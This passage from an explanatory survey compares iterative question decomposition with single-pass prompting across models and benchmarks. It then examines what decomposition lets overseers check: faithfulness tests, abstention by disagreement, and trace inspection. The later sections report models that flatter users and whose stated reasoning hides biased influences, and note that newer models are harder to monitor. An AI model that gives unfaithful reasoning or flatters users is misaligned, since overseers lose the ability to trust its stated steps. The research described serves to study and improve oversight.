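Comparisons of iterative decomposition with single-pass prompting should use the same model and scoring for both. They should also account for worked examples, because a system with separate prompts for asking and answering sub-questions usually gets more examples than a single prompt does, and it may choose new ones at every step.

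Giving only the decomposed version a calculator or search engine can also skew the comparison, because the result then reflects the tool as well as the method. Supplying a correct list of sub-questions helps too, because working out what to ask can be the hardest part of a problem.

Decomposition also uses more model calls and usually more tokens. The same number of tokens could instead go to a longer chain of thought in a single pass, or to several single-pass attempts and a vote on their answers. Few published comparisons hold all of these factors fixed.

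### Early results with GPT-J and GPT-3

Dua and colleagues found that on DROP, direct prompting scored 24.9 F1, chain of thought 27.6 and successive prompting 31.9, or 29.9 without its calculator. They used GPT-J for all three methods and drew the examples from the same pool of synthetic and annotated questions.

2.0 points of the 4.3-point lead over chain of thought came from a calculator, which chain of thought didn't have. The other 2.3 came from asking separate questions and finding new examples for each one, and the experiment can't separate those two effects. The lead without the calculator was similar with other pools of examples, at 1.9 points with only synthetic questions and 3.1 with only annotated questions.

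Zhou and colleagues tested least-to-most prompting with code-davinci-002, the strongest GPT-3 model they tried, and reported much larger gains on some tasks and almost none on others.

| Task | Direct, few-shot | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, long commands | 16.7% | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| Last letters of 12 words | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| DROP, football | 62.7% | 59.6% | 73.4% |
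| DROP, other numerical questions | 58.8% | 74.8% | 82.5% |
| GSM8K | 17.1% | 60.9% | 62.4% |

SCAN tests whether a model can translate commands into actions, such as "look thrice after jump" into JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. The chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts shared 14 translation examples, but the least-to-most prompt had eight more examples that showed how to split a long command into short ones. Some of the 83-point gap may come from those extra examples, but probably not all of it, since Khot and colleagues found on their letter task that describing the whole procedure in one prompt worked less well than making separate calls.

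On the last-letter task, Zhou and colleagues tested whether more examples would make chain-of-thought prompting as accurate as least-to-most prompting. With eight examples instead of two, chain-of-thought accuracy on twelve-word lists rose only to 38.4%, although the prompt was then more than four times as long as the least-to-most prompt.

Least-to-most may do better because it adds one letter at a time to an answer it already has. In all five chain-of-thought failures that the researchers print, the model named every last letter correctly but then scrambled, dropped or added letters when it joined them. But least-to-most makes about a dozen calls for a twelve-word list, and the researchers didn't test chain of thought with a dozen attempts and a vote.

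On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting scored 1.5 points higher than chain of thought overall. On problems that needed at least five steps, it scored 45.2%, compared with 39.1% for chain of thought, but on two-step problems it did slightly worse, with 74.5% against 76.7%. Both methods used a single call here, so the comparison measures the value of listing the sub-questions before solving them and doesn't test whether separate calls help.

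These experiments used models from 2021 and 2022 that easily lost track of long procedures. The results are good evidence that decomposition helped such models, especially on inputs longer than the examples, but it offers less benefit to a model that can follow the procedure in one output.

### The same plans for nine models

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (February 2026), Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.1, closed-book on 1,433 questions from six multi-hop datasets.

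The researchers wanted to rule out bad planning as a cause of error, so they prepared a decomposition of every question in advance. A language model drafted the decompositions, and the researchers checked each one by hand. For "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?", the plan is to list the founding members, find the capital of each, and choose the northernmost. Each model then answered every question in three ways:

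- With direct prompting, it received the question and some instructions, and had to return a one-line answer.
- With the plan in one call, it also received the sub-questions and a few worked examples, and it answered all the sub-questions in one output.
- With separate calls, it received one sub-question at a time, with earlier answers filled in. No call included the main question or the other steps until a last call combined the answers.

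Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the nine models, judged whether the answers were correct. The table shows the changes in percentage points for six of the models on two datasets. Bamboogle is a small set of multi-hop questions.

| Model | Bamboogle, direct | Plan in one call | Separate calls | MuSiQue, direct | Plan in one call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | +18.5 | +26.7 | 9.2% | +7.0 | +7.2 |
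| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.5% | +26.8 | +22.8 | 24.5% | +9.6 | +6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7% | +26.8 | +29.3 | 23.0% | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6% | +3.2 | +2.4 | 53.9% | +0.4 | −7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | +1.6 | +1.5 | 47.5% | +5.0 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.7% | −8.1 | −3.2 | 37.2% | +0.4 | −1.4 |

Bamboogle has only 123 questions, so GPT-5.1's gain of 2.4 points there amounts to three questions. Its loss on MuSiQue is about 22 of 282 questions.

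The pattern across all six datasets is more reliable than any single result. For each of the six models with 72 billion parameters or fewer, the plan in one call raised average accuracy by about 10 to 12 points, and separate calls raised it by 5 to 14. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the plan in one call changed the average by less than a point, while separate calls lowered it by 3 to 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3 points with either method. The three strongest models did worse with separate calls than with direct prompting in 16 of 18 model-dataset pairs.

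The gains for the smaller models are real but hard to attribute to iterative decomposition, because the baseline is direct prompting and the study has no condition in which a model writes an ordinary chain of thought without a plan. A chain of thought alone might have produced much of Qwen2.5-72B's gain on Bamboogle.

Separate calls also added little to the plan. Llama-3.1-8B (by 3.4 points) and Qwen2.5-72B (by 1.1) were the only two of the nine models that did better on average with separate calls than with the plan in one call. The one-call prompt had the advantage of worked examples, so this comparison isn't perfectly even either.

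In practice, a model would also have to write its own plan. When the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B decompose 120 of the questions, they judged 103 of the plans (86%) valid. A system that relied on those plans would lose some of the measured gain.

### Have the strongest models internalized the steps?

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that decomposition stops helping the strongest models because these models have already internalized the necessary chains of reasoning. They call this a ceiling effect. The term fits Bamboogle, where GPT-5.1 already gets 85% right. It fits MuSiQue less well, because GPT-5.1 gets only 54% right there and decomposition still doesn't help.

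A simpler explanation is that these models weren't answering directly. GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort, so it could work through the question in hidden text before giving its one-line answer. Across the nine models, "direct" answers used an average of 199 output tokens, far more than one line needs. For a reasoning model, the experiment therefore compared the researchers' steps with steps the model generated itself, so it doesn't show that the model can do without steps.

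Testing that requires the model to answer without writing out any reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built a set of questions for this. One asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) The questions combine facts that rarely appear together, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the combined answer.

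| Accuracy without written reasoning | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Models have become better at combining facts internally, but even Gemini 3 Pro, which is newer than GPT-5.1, missed 40% of the two-hop questions. Combining facts internally could explain why decomposition adds little on some two-hop questions, but it is unlikely to explain results on longer ones.

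Gemini 3 Pro's score is less certain than the others because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of its answer and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone unnoticed. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 also depend on filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question, which adds no information but gives the model more computation before answering. Without filler, the two-hop scores were 46% for Gemini 3 Pro and 17% for Opus 4.

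Recalling the facts seems to account for much of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models* could barely combine two facts even when the prompt contained them.

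Models can also combine internal and written steps. The same paper points out that a model that makes two hops per written step can in principle reason twice as deeply as one that makes a single hop, with a chain of thought of the same length. A decomposition designed for the weaker model would then break the problem into smaller pieces than the stronger one needs.

Separate calls probably made the strongest models worse because each call lacked context. With the plan in one call, GPT-5.1 was 0.4 points more accurate than with direct prompting on MuSiQue and 0.3 points less accurate on FRAMES, another multi-hop dataset. With separate calls, it lost 7.8 and 6.5 points. The plan was the same, but each separate call included only one sub-question. A call that includes only "When was John Smith born?" doesn't show which John Smith the main question is about, and it gives the model no way to check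 whether an earlier answer fits.

A lack of computation can't explain decomposition's lower accuracy, since decomposition used more computation than the direct prompt. Running both the direct prompt and the separate calls took almost six times as many tokens as running the direct prompt alone.

Following a correct plan can also cause a model to miss a question it would otherwise get right. Asked for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the Wilshire Grand Center when it answered directly. When it followed the plan, it correctly identified California but then named the Salesforce Tower. The plan helped in other cases. GPT-5.1 gave the wrong year for the start of work on the world's second-longest road tunnel when it answered directly, but gave the right year after naming the tunnel. For GPT-5.1, these gains and losses roughly canceled out.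 When both answers were wrong, the model often lacked a fact that no sub-question could supply.

### Two-hop questions across languages

Closed-book tests require a model both to remember facts and to combine them. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz largely removed the need to remember facts by giving the model documents that contained them, written in different languages. For example, one question was what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one says that she was chief of protocol.

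The researchers took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and removed any that their models could answer with one of the necessary documents missing. That left 1,312 questions, 803 of them with two hops. They translated the material into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and ran most of their tests on Gemma-3-27B.

Mixing languages made the questions harder, especially those with more hops. When at least one document was in another language, F1 on English questions fell from 56.1 to 50.8 for two hops and from 40.5 to 30.9 for four.

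Researchers compared two ways to help a language model answer two-hop questions. One was chain-of-thought prompting with no examples, only an instruction to think step by step. The other used three calls, in which the model answered the first sub-question, then the second with the first answer inserted, and then the original question with both sub-questions and their answers in the prompt. The three-call method did better on the full set of two-hop questions in all five languages.

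On questions that Gemma had got wrong despite answering both sub-questions correctly, the three-call method raised F1 from 7.2 to 39.8. The starting score was low partly because these questions were chosen for the model's failure on them. The final score is surprisingly low, since the answer to the second sub-question is normally the answer to the whole question. F1 only counts matching words, so incomplete answers and answers in the wrong language may account for some of the shortfall.

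Answering step by step can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the system passes on a wrong sub-answer. With documents in mixed languages, Gemma got the first sub-question wrong in 12% of the English two-hop questions that it had answered correctly as a whole, and in 33% of the Chinese ones. The improvement on the full set suggests that Gemma gained more correct answers than it lost.

Meng, Mohammed and Monz describe the method as a diagnostic upper bound because they supplied the correct sub-questions, which chain-of-thought prompting did not get. Their results, like those for the smaller models in the closed-book study, show that a mid-sized model can benefit from a good plan, but not that it would benefit as much from one it wrote itself.

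### Comparisons with equal computation

Decomposition can considerably increase the amount of text a model processes. *π-CoT* (2025) reports that on HotpotQA, a single search used about 3,500 prompt tokens per question, compared with 14,500 for Self-ask and 62,300 for IRCoT. Much of this was repeated text that the software could store and reuse. Without the stored text, IRCoT's total drops to about 10,800 tokens, roughly three times that of a single search.

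*Hi-Q* (2026) tests a retrieval system for multi-hop questions against least-to-most prompting and Self-ask on 2,417 MuSiQue questions. It leaves out DecomP because that method would have needed too many calls.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave each method the same budget of thinking tokens, which covered reasoning but not prompts or final answers. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES and on four-hop questions from MuSiQue. The prompts contained questions but no passages.

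The single-pass method could use the whole budget in one call. In the system closest to decomposition, a planner wrote a list of steps, a separate call carried out each one, and a final call produced the answer. The steps shared the budget equally. Each step's call included the original question, the full plan and the earlier results, so this system avoided the isolation that probably hurt GPT-5.1. Tran and Kiela also tested other arrangements, including a debate in which two copies of the model answered independently and then criticized each other.

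The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two datasets.

| Thinking-token budget | One call | Planned steps | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 500 or more tokens, a single call was more accurate on average than planned steps. With 1,000 tokens, it was more accurate for every model on both datasets, by margins ranging from one point for Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES to almost nine points for the DeepSeek model on MuSiQue.

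The apparent exception at 100 tokens is mostly a measurement problem. Nearly all of the difference comes from the Gemini models, which don't keep strictly to the token budget. On MuSiQue, with the same 100-token budget for both methods, Gemini 2.5 Pro's visible reasoning averaged 124 words in one call and 391 words across the planned steps.

This problem makes the results at larger budgets more convincing. With 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning with planned steps as in one call, but was less accurate (28.7% against 33.1%). The DeepSeek model rarely needed its full budget. With up to 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, it scored 41.7% in one call, using an average of 724 tokens, and 32.7% with planned steps, using an average of 1,124.

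The wording of the single prompt also affects accuracy, so a multi-call system can outperform a plain single prompt but not a better-worded one. Tran and Kiela tested a single prompt that told the model to consider at least two interpretations of the question before answering. With 2,000 tokens on MuSiQue, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 33.4% to 36.9%, while multi-call debate reached 34.9%.

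### Why one call did better

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument for one call. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single call has in its context, and M the messages that a multi-call system passes on. Because the system produces M from C, M can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Therefore, the best possible predictor given C makes no more errors than the best possible one given only M.

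The theorem is correct, but it doesn't predict much about real models. A perfect predictor wouldn't benefit from a chain of thought either, because reasoning the model produces from the question can't add information about the answer. Real models benefit a great deal because they can't extract all the information in the question in one step. Tran and Kiela accept that a system with several calls could outperform a single call that uses its context badly.

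One experiment tested whether separate steps can limit the damage from corrupted reasoning by altering the text of Qwen3-30B's reasoning before it gave its answer. A single call was still more accurate than planned steps when 30% of the words were replaced with random ones, but planned steps were clearly more accurate at 70%. Replacing words with a mask symbol had a similar effect, but planned steps were never more accurate when irrelevant sentences were added. The experiment supports the idea that separate steps can help, though random words in a model's own reasoning are an unusual kind of damage. It is weaker evidence about long or confusing documents.

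The individual errors are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 MuSiQue questions with a budget of 1,000 tokens.

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both methods right | 265 |
| Only one call right | 124 |
| Only planned steps right | 72 |
| Both wrong | 714 |

With planned steps, the model considered about twice as many people, places and other named things as it did in a single call. This sometimes led it to an answer that the single call missed, but more often it drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single call was right, the correct answer appeared in the reasoning for the planned steps but not in the final answer. A better final call could recover some of these. The single call lost nine correct answers in the same way.

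The two methods also complement each other, since planned steps solve some problems that one call doesn't. One call got 33% of the questions right, while a system that always chose the better of the two methods' answers would have got 39%, though no such system exists.

The experiment is only a limited test of iterative decomposition, because the planner wrote every step before the model had answered any of them and so couldn't change a question in light of an earlier answer. Being able to adapt questions this way should matter most on four-hop questions. In Lee and Lim's retrieval experiment, writing sub-questions one at a time scored ten points higher on MuSiQue than writing them all at the start. Madhwal and colleagues also used fixed plans, so neither their study nor this experiment shows how a model would do if it chose each sub-question itself and had the same token budget as a single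 call.

### Newer models

Tran and Kiela repeated their MuSiQue test on several versions of Gemini, with no limit on thinking. Stronger versions did better with both methods, but planned steps never consistently outperformed a single pass. This makes it less likely that the main result depends on one model or on the way Gemini counts tokens.

Some newer models have improved when decomposition was combined with other techniques. GPT-5.2 could also run code on LongCoT-mini, and the system for GPT-5.5 also rewrote its searches on BrowseComp-Plus, so neither gain can be attributed to the sub-questions alone.

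When an input is too long for one call, or the facts have to be searched for, extra calls can give the model information it wouldn't otherwise have. For a short question whose facts the model learned in training, extra calls mostly reorganize reasoning that a strong model can do in one call.

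## What decomposition lets an overseer check

Sub-questions leave a record that an overseer (a person or program that checks the model's work) can read, even when they don't make a strong model more accurate. In the Namibia example, an overseer who doesn't know the final answer can still look up whether Sam Nujoma was the first President. But the record can mislead if the model reached its answer some other way.

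### Faithful reasoning

Reasoning is faithful if the stated steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Faithful reasoning can still be incorrect, as when a model follows a mistaken step to a wrong answer. The stated steps can also be true but unfaithful, if the model would have given the same answer without them.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) looks for two kinds of unfaithfulness. In ignored reasoning, the model writes out steps but doesn't use them. In biased reasoning, something in the prompt influences the answer, and the steps justify that answer without mentioning the influence. The paper cites an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave answers biased against certain demographic groups and never mentioned the bias in their chains of thought.

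Answering each sub-question in a fresh context could reduce biased reasoning. Suppose a user asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore and adds, "I think the answer is no." In a chain of thought, the model recalls the dates with this remark in its context, and it may settle on dates that support the user's answer. A handler that receives only "When was the band The Shins formed?" is not exposed to the remark. The protection is partial, because the decomposer and the call that gives the final answer still receive it.

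### Testing factored decomposition

The version of factored decomposition that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested has three stages:

1. **Decomposition.** The model receives the question and writes a list of sub-questions, some of which may refer to the answers of others.
2. **Sub-question answering.** The model answers each sub-question that doesn't depend on another, each in its own context. It then receives the answers and updates the list, dropping some sub-questions and filling in the missing names in others. These two stages alternate until the model signals that it has enough information.
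3. **Recomposition.** The model receives the original question with all the sub-questions and answers, and chooses the final answer.

They compared factored decomposition with an ordinary chain of thought and with a one-context variant, in which the model writes and answers its sub-questions one at a time in a single output. The variant uses the same question-and-answer format, but the model has the original question in context at every step.

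The model was built on the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. It answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets: HotpotQA (yes/no questions only), StrategyQA (questions like the earlier one about Aristotle's laptop), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

Two of the tests altered the model's reasoning. In the truncation test, the researchers cut it off after each step and asked the model for an answer. A higher score means the model needed more of its reasoning to reach its usual answer. In the corruption test, they had the model add a mistake to one step, continue from there and answer again.

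The other two tests biased the prompt in ways the model was unlikely to mention. In one, the correct choice in every worked example was "A". In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer.

| | Direct, few-shot | Chain of thought | One-context variant | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
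| Accuracy change, examples always "A" | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Accuracy change, user suggests a wrong answer | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

Factored decomposition did best on all four tests, but it got about 50 fewer of the 1,200 questions right than chain of thought. The "always A" test does little to distinguish the three methods in which the model writes out its reasoning, since their differences are small and the researchers attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise.

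The one-context variant was almost as accurate as chain of thought, and planted mistakes changed its answers three times as often. But when the user suggested a wrong answer, it did worse than chain of thought, and both did worse than direct prompting. The question-and-answer format apparently makes a model rely more on what it has written, but doesn't stop the user's suggestion from affecting what it writes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rate the variant as more faithful than chain of thought, because they give each type of test equal weight. An overseer worried mainly about hidden influences would have reason to prefer chain of thought.

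Even with factored decomposition, the model's answers often didn't depend on its own steps. On inspection, more than two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained a mistake that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but only 33.6% of the answers changed. Some answers may have stayed the same by luck, since half the questions had only two choices.

Another experiment in the paper shows how a bias score can improve for the wrong reason. Users introduced themselves as holding a view, then asked a related question about philosophy, politics or language technology. A model that didn't flatter users would disagree with them about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 4.7% of answers with chain of thought and 14.7% with factored decomposition.

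But the chains of thought included explicit discussion of what the user would want to hear, so the bias wasn't hidden. Factored decomposition probably did better only because its badly worded sub-questions left out the user's views. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore don't count this result as clear evidence of greater faithfulness.

The model also wrote some sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, and sometimes repeated them after getting no answer. In other cases, the sub-answers supported two different choices and the model picked one without saying why, so an overseer reading the record would not see how it chose.

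### What a changed answer shows

If a planted mistake changes the answer, the model relied on the altered text, but that doesn't prove that the original text was a faithful account. A model given the false statement that The Shins formed in 2010 may use that date even if its original answer came from memory. The test can also underrate faithfulness, because a model that notices the mistake, points it out and keeps its answer looks as if it ignored its reasoning.

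Some researchers define faithfulness as this kind of reliance. *LIFT* (2025) changes one step in the reasoning r to produce r′, then measures how much less likely the model becomes to give its original answer a to the question q:

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

LIFT then fine-tunes the model to raise this score. Such training could make a model follow its written steps more closely without revealing what led it to write them.

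*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) set a stricter test for reasoning models. It inserted a flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning, for a different answer from the one the model had reached by itself. To pass, the model had to change its reasoning or its answer in response, and explain any change of position. A model could pass by following the flawed argument to its conclusion, but it failed if it returned to its old answer without comment.

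Han and colleagues found that twelve open-weight reasoning models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because of contradictions or unexplained changes of position. Failures were most common in math and code. Comparisons within model families suggested that adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning can reduce faithfulness even when accuracy does not fall. After controlling for model and task, they found that accuracy was a weak indicator of faithfulness.

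The paper's formula may somewhat overestimate the failure rate. An overseer would want a model to explain the flaw and then return to its original answer, but the formula also counts this as a failure, because neither the model's position nor its answer has changed.

A more direct test is to change the model's internal activations. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small Qwen3 models lookup problems of two to six hops, using invented names so that the models couldn't answer from memory. They first replaced a name in the model's written reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed to match. Then they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal representation of the name, using activations recorded when the model had written a different name.

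With the 4-billion-parameter model, editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, and changing the internal representation did so 76.9% of the time. The gap was 20.2 points on two-hop problems and 6.6 points on six-hop ones, so text editing overstated reliance most on the easiest problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating text-editing scores as upper bounds.

The 76.9% is fairly close to the most this method could show, because changing the model's representation of the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time. The original name also remained in the text, which may have kept some answers from changing. The 1.7-billion-parameter model relied on its steps much less, and its score fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six.

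Neither RFEval nor this experiment used separate calls, so they don't test factored decomposition. But they suggest that the corruption scores from 2023 are more useful for ranking methods than for measuring how faithful each method is.

### What separate calls guarantee

Separate calls offer some assurance that doesn't depend on these tests. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterated Decomposition* that nobody can verify that a chain of thought was necessary for the answer that follows it. But if one call writes the reasoning, and a second call receives that reasoning and nothing else that would let it solve the task, then the reasoning must have contributed to the answer.

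Few systems fully meet this condition. In successive prompting, the handler that receives "Who kicked the 42-yard field goal?" doesn't see the main question, so an overseer can trace the number 42 back to an earlier answer. In factored decomposition, however, the last call receives the original question as well as the sub-answers, so a model that has memorized the answer can give it without using anything the other calls produced.

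The guarantee also covers only what passes between calls, so an overseer can't use it to learn why a handler gave 1996 as the year The Shins formed, or why the decomposer chose its sub-questions. A decomposer biased toward one answer from the start could generate only sub-questions about evidence that supports it, and every sub-answer could still be true.

### Withholding an answer when two methods disagree

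An overseer can also use decomposition to check a direct answer. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, the closed-book study described earlier, the system asks each question once directly and once with a plan of sub-questions. Another model compares the final answers, and if they differ, the system replies "I don't know". The paper calls this disagreement-based abstention. It should work if a model answers consistently when it knows the facts but gives different answers when it is guessing.

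Madhwal and colleagues compared it with three other ways to detect wrong answers. One asks the model, "Are you sure?" Another lets the model say "I don't know" and gives it 15 worked examples, four with the answer "I don't know" and the rest with correct answers. The third collects seven direct answers and withholds a response unless at least four agree.

Here, precision is the share of withheld answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the system withheld. F1 combines the two with the formula given earlier, but it now counts whole answers instead of words. These are the results for GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle. (The precision figures for "Are you sure?" and "I don't know" are calculated from the published recall and F1.)

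| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the plan in one call | 86% | 63% | 73% |
| Disagreement with separate calls | 69% | 47% | 56% |
| "Are you sure?" | 64% | 37% | 47% |
| Option to say "I don't know" | 67% | 32% | 43% |
| Vote of seven direct answers | 50% | 18% | 26% |

GPT-5.1 got only 19 of these 123 questions wrong. Comparing its direct answers with those from the one-call plan caught 12 of the 19 errors but also withheld two correct answers.

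Results on the other datasets were less consistent. F1 also depends on how often the model is wrong, so the last row of this table shows the F1 score for withholding every answer, calculated from GPT-5.1's accuracy.

| F1 for GPT-5.1 | Bamboogle | Mintaka | HotpotQA | FRAMES | CRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, plan in one call | 73% | 43% | 70% | 58% | 53% | 66% |
| Disagreement, separate calls | 56% | 48% | 64% | 66% | 49% | 64% |
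| "Are you sure?" | 47% | 42% | 51% | 51% | 66% | 38% |
| "I don't know" | 43% | 31% | 58% | 24% | 60% | 27% |
| Withholding everything | 27% | 24% | 42% | 43% | 52% | 63% |

On MuSiQue, using disagreement to decide which answers to withhold was far more useful than withholding everything, though its F1 was barely higher. With the one-call plan, the system withheld about 100 of the 282 answers, and about three-quarters of those were wrong. Accuracy on the questions it did answer was about 70%, compared with 54% for all the direct answers. F1 is even less informative for weaker models. Llama-3.3-70B got so many MuSiQue questions wrong that withholding everything would have matched the method's F1 of 86%.

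The seven-answer vote also did better with a stricter rule. Madhwal and colleagues tried every possible threshold on three datasets, and requiring six or all seven answers to agree worked best. Under this rule, voting had a higher average F1 than disagreement with the one-call plan when the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro (67% against 61%), but disagreement remained clearly ahead with Llama-3.3-70B (89% against 67%).

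The method can't catch a mistake that the model makes both when it answers directly and when it decomposes the question. This was common on CRAG, where comparing GPT-5.1's direct answers with its answers from the one-call plan caught only 40% of its mistakes. Asking "Are you sure?" worked better there, and withholding an answer if either check failed raised F1 to 75%.

A disagreement also doesn't show which answer is right. When GPT-5.1's direct answer disagreed with the answer from its one-call plan, both were wrong 67% of the time. Only the plan's answer was right in 15% of the disagreements, and only the direct answer in 18%.

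Some of these cases also bear on faithfulness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. When it answered directly, it gave the correct date, Larry Elmore's. When it followed the plan, it named Keith Parkinson as the artist and gave a date for him. An overseer who read those steps as an explanation of the direct answer would have the wrong artist.

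The main results also depend on plans that people had checked. With a bad plan, the two answers could differ even if the direct one was correct. The method also uses many tokens, as mentioned earlier, while asking "Are you sure?" uses only about a quarter more than a direct answer.

### People inspecting the steps

People can also use the record to find out which step went wrong and fix it. Reppert and colleagues developed a procedure for this at Ought, the organization that built the research assistant Elicit. They call it iterated decomposition, but it is the developer who iterates, by revising a program made of several model calls:

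1. The developer writes a simple decomposition of the task.
2. The program runs on examples with known answers.
3. The developer or a model scores the results.
4. For each failure, the developer looks through the inputs and outputs of every call to find the step that caused it.
5. The developer improves that step, for example by splitting it further or rewriting its prompt, and repeats the process.

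ICE (Interactive Composition Explorer), a tool built to make this inspection practical, displays every call in a run as a tree. A developer can open any call to see its exact prompt and output, or compare all the calls that did the same job.

One task was to determine whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. The starting program selected one paragraph of the paper as the most relevant and had GPT-3 answer from it. It wrongly reported that 14 trials had no placebo, and in every case it had selected the wrong paragraph. The developers therefore had the model check every paragraph for evidence of a placebo. They also added steps to list the groups in the trial and check whether one had received a placebo, as they did when reading a paper themselves.

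Accuracy on new papers rose from 71% to 98% for detecting a placebo, and from 25% to 65% for describing it. The traces, unlike the final scores, showed that nearly all the improvement in detection came from checking every paragraph. The steps modeled on human reading contributed almost nothing, because they repeatedly produced the answer that patients might have been able to tell which group they were in.

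The same procedure helped with two other tasks.

| Task | Test size | Starting program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describing the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Reporting how well patients followed the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-technology papers (QASPER) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

In four-fifths of the errors on how well patients followed the treatment, the program answered that the paper didn't mention this when it did. To see how much better paragraph selection could help, the developers gave the answering step the correct paragraphs, and accuracy rose to 77%. The remaining errors therefore came from the answering step, which often left out numbers. Adding worked examples fixed many of these errors. The developers reused this program for QASPER with examples from the new subject, so the improvements weren't limited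 to medical papers.

The test sets are small, and the gain in describing placebos amounts to eight papers. Much of the improvement came from finding better paragraphs and adding examples rather than from decomposition. A simple keyword search also detected placebos 94% of the time, but described only 10% of them correctly.

The developers also had the correct answers, so they knew which runs to inspect. An overseer usually needs help most when nobody knows the answer, and would then have to judge each step without being told that something had gone wrong. Judging a step such as "Does this paragraph mention a placebo?" is easier than judging the whole task.

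Reppert and colleagues wanted people to supervise the reasoning process because training on results alone can reward answers that merely look good. But they expected training on results to "eventually crush" process supervision on performance unless developers had better tools for building and checking decompositions.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A sub-answer may then be all an overseer can see of the model's work on a sub-question. The overseer can still check a sub-answer such as "Sam Nujoma" against an encyclopedia, however the model arrived at it. But developers have a reason to use fewer sub-questions when a model can handle larger ones, and this leaves more unseen work between checkable answers. An overseer may therefore need a problem split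 into smaller steps than the model needs to solve it.
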